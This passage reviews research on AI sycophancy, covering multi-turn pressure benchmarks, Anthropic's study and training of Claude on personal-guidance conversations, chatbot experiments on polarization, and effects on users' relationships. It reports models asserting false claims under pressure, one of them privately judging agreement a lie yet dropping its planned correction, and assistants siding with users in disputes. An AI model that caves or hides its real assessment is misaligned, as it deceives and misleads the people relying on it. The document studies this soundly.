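Five messages may be too few to show how a model behaves with a determined user. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a second AI to play a user who is confidently wrong and disputes the answer for up to 25 turns. The second AI reads each reply, then chooses its next challenge from 24 tactics, nearly all of them recognized fallacies. It is not allowed to concede and must find a new argument each time. Because none of its arguments is any good, there is little risk of mistaking a justified change of answer for caving.

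The researchers counted a *collapse* only when the model asserted the false claim as true in its own voice. Half of the 200 starting questions rested on a factual error, and the other half asked for advice based on a stereotype.

| Model | False facts, collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
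| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include two to eight questions per model where the first answer was already wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own score, although a human checker agreed with its judgments on 88% of a sample.

Few people would argue about how traffic lights work for 25 turns, so the results at turn 5 are closer to ordinary use, and they are still bad. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that they detect metal, but gave in at turn 12. In its written reasoning before the reply, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correcting note, but the reply included no such note. Across the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues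 could read, the reasoning still contained the right answer in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In those cases the user hadn't persuaded the model, but a user who saw only the reply couldn't tell.

Appeals to emotion worked best. The model's position weakened in 44% of the turns where the simulated user made one. Someone describing a marriage or a quarrel with a sister will make such appeals without meaning them as a tactic, and much of the emotion will be relevant.

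Neither set of questions is much like a personal dispute, where there is often no correct answer for a model to defend. *FIGS* comes closer, with 500 scenarios that include intimate relationships, family and friends. Its simulated users also behave more like real ones, repeating a request or citing their own experience over five messages. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models and found that they tended to give in under sustained pressure. When instructed to put accuracy first, the models held out but became cold, and sometimes ignored what the user had said about their feelings. The failure rates don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because the scenarios are deliberately hard. The researchers wrote two versions of each and, where they could, kept one on which another model had failed.

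Long conversations don't make every kind of sycophancy worse in every model. Klem and Peters describe an earlier audit by Kirgis and colleagues, who held 20-turn conversations with two OpenAI models and rated how strongly each praised the user, on a scale that went up to 3. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 averaged 0.78. Overt praise is the easiest kind of sycophancy to notice and probably the easiest to remove through training.

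An assistant's memory of the user can also matter. We saw earlier that a profile of the user makes inappropriate agreement more common in single answers. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested personalization in arguments. One model defended a position while another, playing the user, kept disputing it. In some runs the defender also had a description of the user, and in others the simulated user argued from personal experience. Personalization consistently made models more emotionally attuned to the user, but its effect on their independence depended on the role they were playing. Memory might even help a critic who isn't there. If Dana had told the assistant in March that the savings were for a new roof, an assistant that remembered this could bring it up in June.

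### What happened in real conversations with Claude

All of these tests use simulated users or old Reddit posts. Anthropic's April 2026 study uses real conversations, and it is the fullest account of how an assistant behaves when people ask it what to do. It covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people wanted personal guidance. Health made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

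A Claude model then graded each conversation for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Because relationships came up far more often than spirituality, they accounted for the largest share of sycophantic conversations, roughly a third.

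In these conversations, Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. Anthropic says Claude shouldn't, for example, confirm that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user. That is awkward for someone like Lea, whose partner may really be manipulating her, but Claude could still tell her that what she describes is worrying without claiming to know what her partner is thinking.

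Users argued with Claude in 21% of the conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all guidance conversations, the grader found sycophancy in 18% of those where the user argued and 9% of those where the user didn't.

Anthropic suggests pushback as one reason relationship advice went wrong so often, but it can't be the main reason if it has the same effect on every subject. Users pushed back six percentage points more often in relationship conversations, and advice went wrong nine points more often when users pushed back. Multiplying the two accounts for only about half a point of the roughly 16-point gap. The rest must come from something else, such as the assistant hearing only one side of an emotional story, or from pushback being much more effective in relationship conversations.

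The comparison also doesn't show that arguing doubled the risk. People have little reason to argue with an assistant that already agrees with them, so pushback mostly occurs in conversations where Claude has said something unwelcome. The grader found no sycophancy in 82% of the conversations with pushback. All four models in *SPINE* did worse than that on false facts by turn 5, though two of them did better on stereotypes. The two results aren't directly comparable, because real users are less persistent than simulated ones and are sometimes right.

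The 9% also can't be compared directly with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues reported, because the two figures measure different things. Cheng and colleagues used only posts in which readers had blamed the poster, so every endorsement counted against the model. Many of Claude's users, though, probably had sensible plans that deserved agreement. Klem and Peters tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 that same spring, and in the app it cleared both sides of a conflict in 38% of cases.

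### Training against it

Anthropic used what it learned to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It collected the ways users had got Claude to give in, such as criticizing its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It then wrote artificial relationship problems that followed these patterns. For each problem, the model in training produced two replies, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behavior.

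Anthropic tested the new model on real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, and which users had chosen to share through the feedback button. It gave the new model the first part of each conversation as though the new model had written the earlier replies, then graded what it wrote next. This is a demanding test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said.

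On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It also improved in other areas, although the new training problems were all about relationships. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages came across as anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept changing its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

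The rate halved on a test made up of unusual conversations, which users had chosen to share and in which an earlier Claude had already failed, so the 25% rate in ordinary relationship conversations may not have halved too. Selecting conversations where an earlier Claude had failed may also have made the older models look worse than they would on a fresh set. Anthropic acknowledges that many things change between one model and the next, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. The company also used Claude to grade its own models. Its staff checked only a small number of the grader's decisions, and the grader may share the blind spots of the models it grades. Nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis, because the conversations are private.

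*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes another way to reduce social sycophancy, warns that training a model to push back may lead it to criticize users who did nothing wrong. Some of the tests above would miss this. A model that blamed both parties in every conflict would never clear both sides, so it would get a perfect score on that part of *ELEPHANT*. A low score such as Gemini's could therefore reflect even-handedness, harshness or both.

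Lea has the most to lose from a harsh assistant. If she asks whether it is normal to want to see friends, an assistant that has been trained to be cautious about one-sided accounts of relationships may answer that her partner probably has reasons and that she should try to understand them. Researchers could use the paired stories to check for this, because Reddit's readers had cleared one of the two narrators in each pair. They could report how often a model blames that narrator, alongside the share of conflicts in which it clears both sides.

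## Does an agreeing assistant make views more extreme, as like-minded groups do?

Dana hoped to open a café, discussed the plan with an assistant, and announced at breakfast that it held up. Dana's spouse might reasonably suspect that the conversation had pushed Dana further towards it. Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that people who discuss a matter with others who lean the same way tend to end up with a more extreme version of their original view, an effect called *group polarization*. An assistant that usually takes the user's side resembles a like-minded group, but experiments with chatbots have produced results that seem to contradict each other. In one of them, a sycophantic assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

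### What discussion does to a group

Sunstein (1999) recounts in *The Law of Group Polarization* that before 1961, people usually assumed a committee would compromise and so take fewer risks than its members would alone. J. A. F. Stoner tested this for a master's thesis by giving male graduate students of industrial management twelve dilemmas, one of which is close to Dana's. In it, someone with a secure job for life could leave for a new company with an uncertain future, and the students had to say how likely the company must be to prove financially sound before the person should go. They wrote down their own answers, agreed on one as a group, and then gave their private opinions again, knowing that these could differ from the group's.

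In 12 of the 13 groups, the agreed answers were riskier than the members' typical first answers. Private opinions also moved towards risk, but less uniformly: 39% became riskier, 16% more cautious and 45% stayed the same. Such discussions therefore polarize opinion on average, but leave many people's views unchanged.

Psychologists named this the *risky shift*, but other dilemmas reliably moved groups towards caution, including whether to get married and whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. The direction depended on which way the members leaned at the start, and groups that started further from the middle moved more. Moscovici and Zavalloni extended the idea from risk to opinions in 1969. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) summarizes their procedure, in which participants rated their opinions alone, discussed them until the group agreed,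 and then rated them alone again. Discussion moved opinions further in the direction the group had initially favoured. Isenberg's 1986 review, on which Sunstein relies, likewise defines polarization as discussion strengthening a tendency the members already had.

Sunstein called the pattern a law because it turned up in so many settings, and he later helped test it on American politics. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. The sample was small, but this happened on all three issues.

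Objectors can polarize too. Dana's spouse and sister may each have been mildly worried about the café, then talked on the phone and become firmly opposed before either spoke to Dana. A more extreme view isn't always worse. Three of Lea's friends might each notice a different troubling thing about her partner and think little of it. If they then tell each other what they noticed, they may all become seriously worried, with good reason.

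Discussion doesn't always polarize people. The political scientist James Fishkin runs *deliberative polls*, in which varied groups discuss public issues after receiving material on the competing claims. Sunstein notes that these groups do not polarize systematically, and attributes this to the setting. In the experiments that produce polarization, the participants supply all the arguments. An assistant is an outside source of arguments, like the material in Fishkin's polls, but it tends to agree with whoever is asking.

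### Can one assistant do what a group does?

Researchers have proposed three explanations for polarization. Sunstein reports strong evidence for the first two, and both may apply in the same discussion.

One explanation is that the arguments like-minded people share mostly favour one side. Suppose three friends all like the idea of Dana's café. Each has thought of two points in its favour that the others haven't, and all three have thought of the same objection, the winter. After they talk, each knows six points for the café and still only one against. No one has flattered anyone or hidden anything, but the case for the café now looks three times as strong.

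A single assistant can easily produce the same effect. It could probably list a dozen reasons not to open a café, including some that a few friends might not think of, so any slant comes from which reasons it mentions. Dana's description and the assistant's tendency to agree both affect that selection. As discussed earlier, Batista and Griffiths model an assistant that supplies only examples that fit the user's view.

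Another explanation is that people compare themselves with others. Many people like to think of themselves as a little bolder than average. When they hear the others' positions and discover that their own is ordinary, they take a bolder one. In one study that Sunstein cites, people shifted towards risk after merely learning the others' positions, though only about half as far as they did after discussion.

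This explanation doesn't fit an assistant well, because Dana has no reason to try to seem bolder than a chatbot or to impress it. If the assistant calls the plan courageous, Dana might even feel less pressure to take a bolder position, because the praise implies that Dana is already bold. The assistant could still prompt a comparison with other people, for example by mentioning how many office workers have left to start something of their own.

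An article published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences describes the third explanation, corroboration. People with extreme views tend to be more confident, and people tend to become more extreme as they gain confidence. When others seem to share their view, they feel surer of it and adopt a more extreme version of it. In experiments that Robert Baron and colleagues reported in 1996, people's views became more extreme simply because they learned that others agreed with them.

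Corroboration from an assistant could make a user's views more extreme if the user mistakes its agreement for a second person's opinion. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, argue that people often make this kind of mistake. They describe people as "Credulous Bayesians", who learn from what others say but don't allow enough for the circumstances in which they say it. One of their examples is a statement made to win approval, and training an assistant on users' ratings encourages much the same thing.

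### Chatbots that researchers told to agree

Steve Rathje and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an agreeing chatbot can polarize people, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They also measured which chatbots people prefer. Hedrih (2026) describes how their three experiments worked in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

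In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how much they supported gun control and how certain they were, then had a short conversation with GPT-4o and rated both again. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the participant's view in one group, and to question the participant's beliefs and introduce other perspectives in another. A third group discussed gun control with the model without these instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

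In the latest version of the paper, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) gives figures from an earlier version, in which the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.7 percentage points and certainty by 4.0, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.3. These changes are small, but they followed a single brief conversation.

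The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of people's views, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. This result matters more for Dana than the main finding, because most people use an assistant as the company supplies it. The experiments give developers a good reason not to build a chatbot designed to agree with users about politics, but they don't show that ordinary chatbots already make views more extreme.

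The third experiment, with 1,183 people, helps separate the explanations for polarization. The researchers tested two versions of both the sycophantic and the disagreeable chatbots, one that gave facts and one that didn't. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one when the chatbots gave facts, but the researchers found no such difference when the chatbots only validated or disagreed. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

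That points to the lopsided pool of arguments as the main cause. If corroboration were the main cause, a chatbot that warmly agreed but offered no facts should also have made people more extreme. So an assistant that praises Dana's courage for ten minutes may affect Dana's views less than one that briskly lists four cafés that did well on similar corners. Dana might also find the second assistant's flattery harder to recognize.

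### Decisions made after talking to an ordinary chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann asked a similar question about choices rather than opinions, and had participants make some choices with a chatbot and some without. To avoid picking decisions that would favour one result, they took 30 from an earlier economics project. The tasks included investing money, sharing money, working out how much tax someone owed, and saying whether they supported a policy that raised incomes but also caused inflation.

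Each participant faced ten of these decisions. For each one, they read the problem, answered two comprehension questions, and said which way they were leaning. They then either made their final choice immediately or first talked for up to four minutes to the ordinary chatbot or the more sycophantic one. The suggested opening message, which participants could edit, told the chatbot which way they leaned. The instructions for the ordinary chatbot imitated the style of products such as ChatGPT.

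To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed arguments for and against each choice. For example, in a task where people decided how much tedious counting to do for money, good hourly pay was an argument for doing more and boredom was an argument for doing less. An AI model read about 10,000 conversations and marked which arguments the chatbot had raised. Human raters who checked a random sample gave similar ratings. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the participant's leaning than when it opposed it. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference was 59 points.

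The main outcome was the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If talking to a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, the gap should grow. Because the tasks used different units, the researchers divided each choice by the standard deviation of choices among people who hadn't talked to a chatbot.

| Before the final choice | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the participant's leaning | Gap between opposite-leaning groups (standard deviations) |
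|---|---|---|
| No conversation | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by about a fifth. If people who leaned towards generosity had otherwise sent a stranger $1 more than people who leaned towards keeping the money, that difference would shrink to about 79 cents. The two groups moved towards each other by similar amounts. The estimated effect was a smaller gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, but it was at least marginally significant in only ten. In the one task with a marginally significant effect in the other direction, people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

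Extra sycophancy almost completely removed this effect. After talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, groups with opposite leanings were about as far apart as if they hadn't talked to a chatbot. So sycophancy did push people towards more extreme choices, as Rathje's team had found, but something else in the conversations made their choices less extreme.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. Only 2.4% correctly predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would narrow it and that sycophancy would have the opposite effect.

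Part of the narrowing may come from how the experiment measured choices. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so someone who leaned towards "yes" could only stay or switch to "no". A conversation that merely confused people would therefore also bring the two groups closer together. When the researchers measured how certain people were that an option was right, instead of which option they chose, in those three tasks, the average narrowing across all tasks fell from about 0.21 to 0.13. But confusion can't explain everything, because people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer.

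In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, a chatbot that mostly takes people's side can still draw them away from their views, because they allow for its usual slant and still learn something from it. Consistent with this, they found that people who used AI at least weekly, and so had more chances to learn how agreeable it is, converged more than others. A listener who makes this allowance is nearly the opposite of Glaeser and Sunstein's credulous listener. But not all the participants saw through the chatbot, since the extra sycophancy affected them.

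A simpler possibility is that the chatbot's arguments were less lopsided than the participants' own. Suppose Dana has thought of four points for the café and one against, or 80% in favour. An assistant that leans Dana's way adds five points for and three against. Dana now has nine points for and four against, so the share in favour has fallen to 69% even though the assistant took Dana's side. A more sycophantic assistant that added six points for and two against would leave the share at 77%, almost where it started. These numbers are invented, but they produce the same pattern as the experiment.

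Both research teams' results also suggest that one-sided information is the part of sycophancy that matters. Across Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the change in the gap better than how much the chatbot agreed with people, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This is only a correlation, but it fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts drive polarization.

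The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, even in tasks without a correct answer. So the conversation could make Dana's plan a little more modest and Dana surer of it. The plan would then be slightly better, but Dana would be less willing to discuss it with their spouse.

### Executives forecast a share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, then either discussed the forecast with peers or consulted ChatGPT, and forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first, while those who talked to peers became more conservative and their forecasts improved.

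Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several explanations for why ChatGPT seemed to carry people away while human company steadied them, and the assistant's agreement with users isn't the main one. ChatGPT may have projected Nvidia's past rise into the future, and the executives may have trusted its answer too much. Someone pessimistic about Nvidia might also have become more optimistic after asking it. That would mean the assistant had its own slant, like the Chinese hospital's chatbot that warned about antibiotics, rather than following the user's.

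The accuracy result is also weaker than it looks, because every forecast was about one stock, Nvidia. If its price had jumped, the optimists would have been right and the same conversations with ChatGPT would have looked like good advice. The finding that ChatGPT users became more optimistic and peers more cautious doesn't depend on the price.

Executives who talked to other executives became more cautious, even though they might seem like-minded. Dana could also have become more cautious after taking the plan to people who run cafés, who might like the idea but still remember their own first January in business.

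### Why the results differ

The findings of Rathje's team and of Conlon and Schwardmann conflict much less than they seem to when we compare similar chatbots. Both teams found that chatbots instructed to agree moved people towards more extreme positions than chatbots without that instruction. Neither found that an ordinary chatbot made people's views more extreme. The experts who predicted a wider gap may have been thinking of a more sycophantic assistant than the one in the experiment.

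The line between instructed and ordinary chatbots is less firm in everyday use. A user who writes "I need you to take my side" is giving much the same instruction as the researchers did. Ordinary assistants may also be closer to the instructed kind on some subjects, such as a problem with a partner, than on others, such as tax. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem they cared about with an affirming, a challenging or an ordinary chatbot. People enjoyed the ordinary chatbot about as much as the affirming one, and it prompted them to think the problem through about as much. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote more, explained their thinking more fully and felt they had learned more. These measures don't show whether anyone's view became more extreme.

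The choice of comparison also affects how large an effect looks. In the earlier figures from Rathje's team, people who talked to the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots ended up about five points apart in extremity. Almost half of that gap came from the disagreeable chatbot making people more moderate. An experiment with only those two chatbots would have found the same gap but could not have shown how much each chatbot contributed. Rathje's control group talked about pets, and Conlon and Schwardmann's did not chat at all, so both studies can show whether a chatbot moved people further than they would have gone without its advice. The study of executives could compare them only with their own first forecasts and with one another.

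Ordinary chatbots brought people closer together on the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied, but not on politics. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tested six ordinary models on 12 topics with 4,088 Americans. Afterwards, supporters of the two parties were slightly further apart than before, but the difference from a control group was small enough that it could be chance (p = 0.07). The researchers repeated the finding that deliberative polls bring the parties closer together, and found no sign that the chatbots did the same. On politics, then, an ordinary assistant does not seem to work like Fishkin's balanced material, and it is unclear whether it works like a group of allies.

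Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral decisions and others, or between tasks with and without a correct answer, so their results don't support the idea that facts settle practical decisions while values drive political ones. They still think chatbots may do more to confirm people's views on matters closer to their identity.

People's familiarity with the question may matter more. Participants in the decision experiment had first seen each problem only minutes earlier, and nobody had objected to their choice. Most American adults have heard the case against their view of gun control many times, so an assistant that raises opposing arguments is unlikely to tell them anything new.

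### A user who has already heard the objection

None of these studies had a person object before the participant turned to the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment resembles Dana's evening in most other ways, because its participants told an ordinary assistant which way they leaned and then made a choice, sometimes with money at stake. But the closest match for a user who has already met objections is the group in Rathje's experiments who discussed politics with a chatbot that had no special instructions. They had probably had to defend their views before, and the experiments included a control group. On average, the conversation didn't make their views significantly more extreme, and as far as the published accounts show, it didn't make them more moderate either.

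The invented count of arguments suggests that the same mildly sycophantic assistant could make Dana more doubtful about the café before Dana hears any objections, but more hopeful afterwards. Dana began with four points in favour and one against, so the assistant's five points in favour and three against would have reduced the favourable share from 80% to 69%. Now suppose that Dana's spouse and sister have added three good points against the café. Dana then has four points on each side, and the same eight points from the assistant raise the favourable share from 50% to 56%.

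If this is right, the reassuring result from Conlon and Schwardmann may not apply to the people who most want an answer to an objection. They have already heard more from the other side than the assistant is likely to offer, so its slanted answer makes the objection seem weaker instead of adding to what they know. That would harm Dana, whose spouse was right to worry about the winter, but it might give Lea a more balanced view after months of hearing that her friends are a bad influence.

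## What happens between the user and the people who objected?

When Dana announced at breakfast that the plan held up, no one had yet answered the spouse's worry about the winter. Dana might return to the subject that evening, apologise for calling the family unsupportive, or take the next disagreement straight to the assistant.

Researchers have studied this almost entirely from the user's side, asking users how right they feel, whether they would apologise, and whom they would rather ask for advice. No published experiment appears to have also questioned the other person in the dispute, so we know much less about how things go for someone like Dana's spouse.

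### Feeling right and making amends

Cheng and colleagues counted how often assistants endorse users and also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts where readers had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong.

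Afterwards they rated, on a seven-point scale, how right their behaviour had been. They also rated three statements: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so it would not happen again. The researchers averaged these three ratings to measure willingness to repair the relationship.

In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Given the same conversations without these instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both endorsed users at rates much closer to the agreeing version's than to the disapproving version's. The agreeing version was therefore a reasonable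 stand-in for the assistants people were using in 2025.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as from an AI or a person | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Each percentage compares people who got agreeing replies with those who got disapproving ones. In the live chats, the two groups differed by about one point on the seven-point scale for feeling in the right and half a point for willingness to repair. Average willingness to repair works out to about 4.9 with the disapproving assistant and 4.4 with the agreeing one, which is still slightly above the middle of the scale. So most users with the agreeing assistant had probably not given up on making amends, but they were less inclined to.

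Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author made a significant difference to either outcome, although people said they trusted a reply more when they believed a person had written it. Agreement had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as objective, which is how Dana saw the assistant. Participants also said they were about 13% more likely to return to the agreeing assistant with similar questions, so someone who uses it for one quarrel may well use it again.

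The participants with imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Cheng and colleagues report that 75% of message writers apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an agreeing one. These figures appear to come from the imagined conflicts, because participants in the live chats were asked only to reflect on the assistant. Cheng and colleagues asked for a message "explaining why you are in the right or in the wrong", and participants had just read an answer to that question. Surprisingly, half of those who read that they were in the right still apologised or admitted fault.

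Willingness to repair may have dropped partly because the agreeing assistant rarely talked about the other person's point of view. It did so in fewer than 10% of its replies in the live chats, while the disapproving assistant did so much more often. But the disapproving assistant was instructed to find the user's behaviour unjustified, so it would naturally talk about the person that behaviour hurt. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of hearing about that person's feelings from the effect of hearing "you were wrong".

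### When repair is the wrong goal

Cheng and colleagues describe willingness to repair as prosocial. That seems fair for the imagined conflicts, since Reddit's readers had blamed the person each time. The live chats are harder to judge because the researchers looked for conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, and nobody decided who had been right.

In one of their examples, a partner is upset because the user went to an ex's art show without mentioning it. An assistant that makes the user less willing to apologise does harm if the user was being secretive, but may do some good if the partner is jealous of every old acquaintance.

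Lea's case shows the problem more clearly. If she agreed that she should apologise for Friday and change something about herself so that it would not happen again, she would score high on willingness to repair. But she would also have given her partner what the partner wanted, so a lower score might be better for her. The researchers also left out serious conflicts to avoid distressing participants, so the experiment provides little evidence about relationships that involve control or abuse.

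The experiments measured intentions within minutes of the conversation, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. Someone who feels completely in the right may still apologise after seeing their partner the next morning. Others may intend to apologise but never do.

### Why another experiment found no extra blame

An assistant that makes people surer they were right may not make them blame the other person more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tested this on 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, those who had used a sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than those who had used a neutral one, and were no worse at considering the other person's perspective.

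Cheng and colleagues used a comparison assistant that treated the user's behaviour as wrong, while Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral one. This difference may explain why their findings seem to contradict each other.

The measured effect of an agreeing assistant depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, people who discuss a conflict with no one rate themselves 4.8 out of 7 for being in the right. An agreeing assistant raises this to 5.2, and a disapproving one lowers it to 4.2. Comparing the two assistants gives a gap of a full point, although agreement caused only 0.4 of it. Comparing the agreeing assistant with a neutral one that leaves people at 4.8 gives a gap of 0.4, which is easier to miss.

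Cheng and colleagues can't say how much each kind of advice contributed to the gap they found, because every participant received advice and gave ratings only afterward. The same problem arose with the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots that discussed politics.

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral assistant because they had found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If Ibrahim's participants did too, the neutral assistant in that study would have seemed slightly agreeable, and the comparison would understate the effect of sycophancy. But Ibrahim and colleagues had removed validating language from the neutral replies, which should have made this less likely.

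The two teams also measured different things, so both results could be right even if they had made the same comparisons. Dana could become surer that there was nothing to apologise for without thinking worse of the spouse. "We just see money differently" blames nobody, but it can still be a reason not to discuss the winter again.

Which comparison is more useful depends on the decision. Cheng's experiments can help a developer who wants to know what would change if an assistant told users they had behaved badly. Dana's spouse might prefer to know whether Dana would have been more open at breakfast without the conversation. Answering that would require a comparison group of people who slept on the quarrel instead of consulting the assistant.

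### Feeling that the matter is settled

Ibrahim and colleagues also studied what happens to a user's other conversations. They began by asking 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate the kinds of support they wanted, either from someone close to them or from an AI. People wanted care and encouragement much more from someone close, but they wanted practical information from both about equally.

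In a second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic one higher for care, encouragement and the confidence it gave them about what to do next, but no higher for practical information. So the sycophantic assistant gave people more of what they mainly look to friends and family for.

The third study comes closest to the situation of someone using an assistant to get around an objection. Its 592 participants named the person they would normally ask about their situation, talked to an assistant, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make that person understand. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough.

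Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 of a standard deviation. The larger one means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the sycophantic assistant would feel more finished with the subject about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistants had the same effect.

The effects were stronger when participants had named a friend or relative than when they had named a romantic partner. Dana might therefore skip a conversation with the sister but still have one with the spouse, who lives with Dana. But participants named someone they would go to for advice, not someone who had already objected. Dana already knew how hard it was to be understood at home, and a finished conversation may appeal more to someone in that position.

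Feeling finished with a subject can also be healthy. Lea has explained many times why she sees her friends, and spending another evening explaining it is unlikely to help her. If the assistant leaves her feeling that she has talked about it enough, she may be right.

### Three weeks of advice

To see whether such effects build up, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Participants with an assistant had four conversations a week, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 topics that the researchers had designed around possibly unwise plans or actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

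People in both the sycophantic and neutral groups still preferred to ask close friends and family for advice, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the trial. It seemed to come mainly from feeling understood rather than from feeling more certain.

The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-life social contact, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. But the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. If Dana responded like the average participant, the family would see Dana as often as before and might not notice any change.

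Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that users were comparing the assistant with the people in their lives. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. That group didn't feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did, but the assistant came closer to matching their friends and family. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

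Another possible explanation is that users came away thinking worse of the people they had discussed. The team ran the experiment with 1,099 people to check this, and the results count against it. But the experiment covered only one conversation, and resentment could take longer to build.

These average effects are small. On the study's measure of intellectual humility, the sycophantic group was no less willing than the neutral group to admit that it could be wrong. Both groups used an assistant, so the difference in satisfaction doesn't show that people with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied than they would have been with no assistant.

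The trial may understate what happens in ordinary use, because it lasted three weeks rather than years and its assistant, unlike many commercial ones, remembered nothing between conversations. It may also overstate what happens, because the researchers paid people to discuss a personal matter every other day and chose topics where flattery could do harm.

Someone who is right to resist an objector could still lose something from this shift. Lea would probably benefit from giving her partner's opinion less weight. But the people in this trial moved towards the assistant and away from close friends and family in general. If Lea did the same, she could also move away from the friends her partner wants her to stop seeing, who can notice that she looks frightened or offer her a spare room.

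### Verdicts on people who aren't there

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Experiments, by contrast, use assistants that researchers have adjusted and people who have agreed to take part. Sharma and McCain were both at Anthropic, Claude's developer, when they wrote the paper.

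The researchers looked for conversations that could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. To protect privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones.

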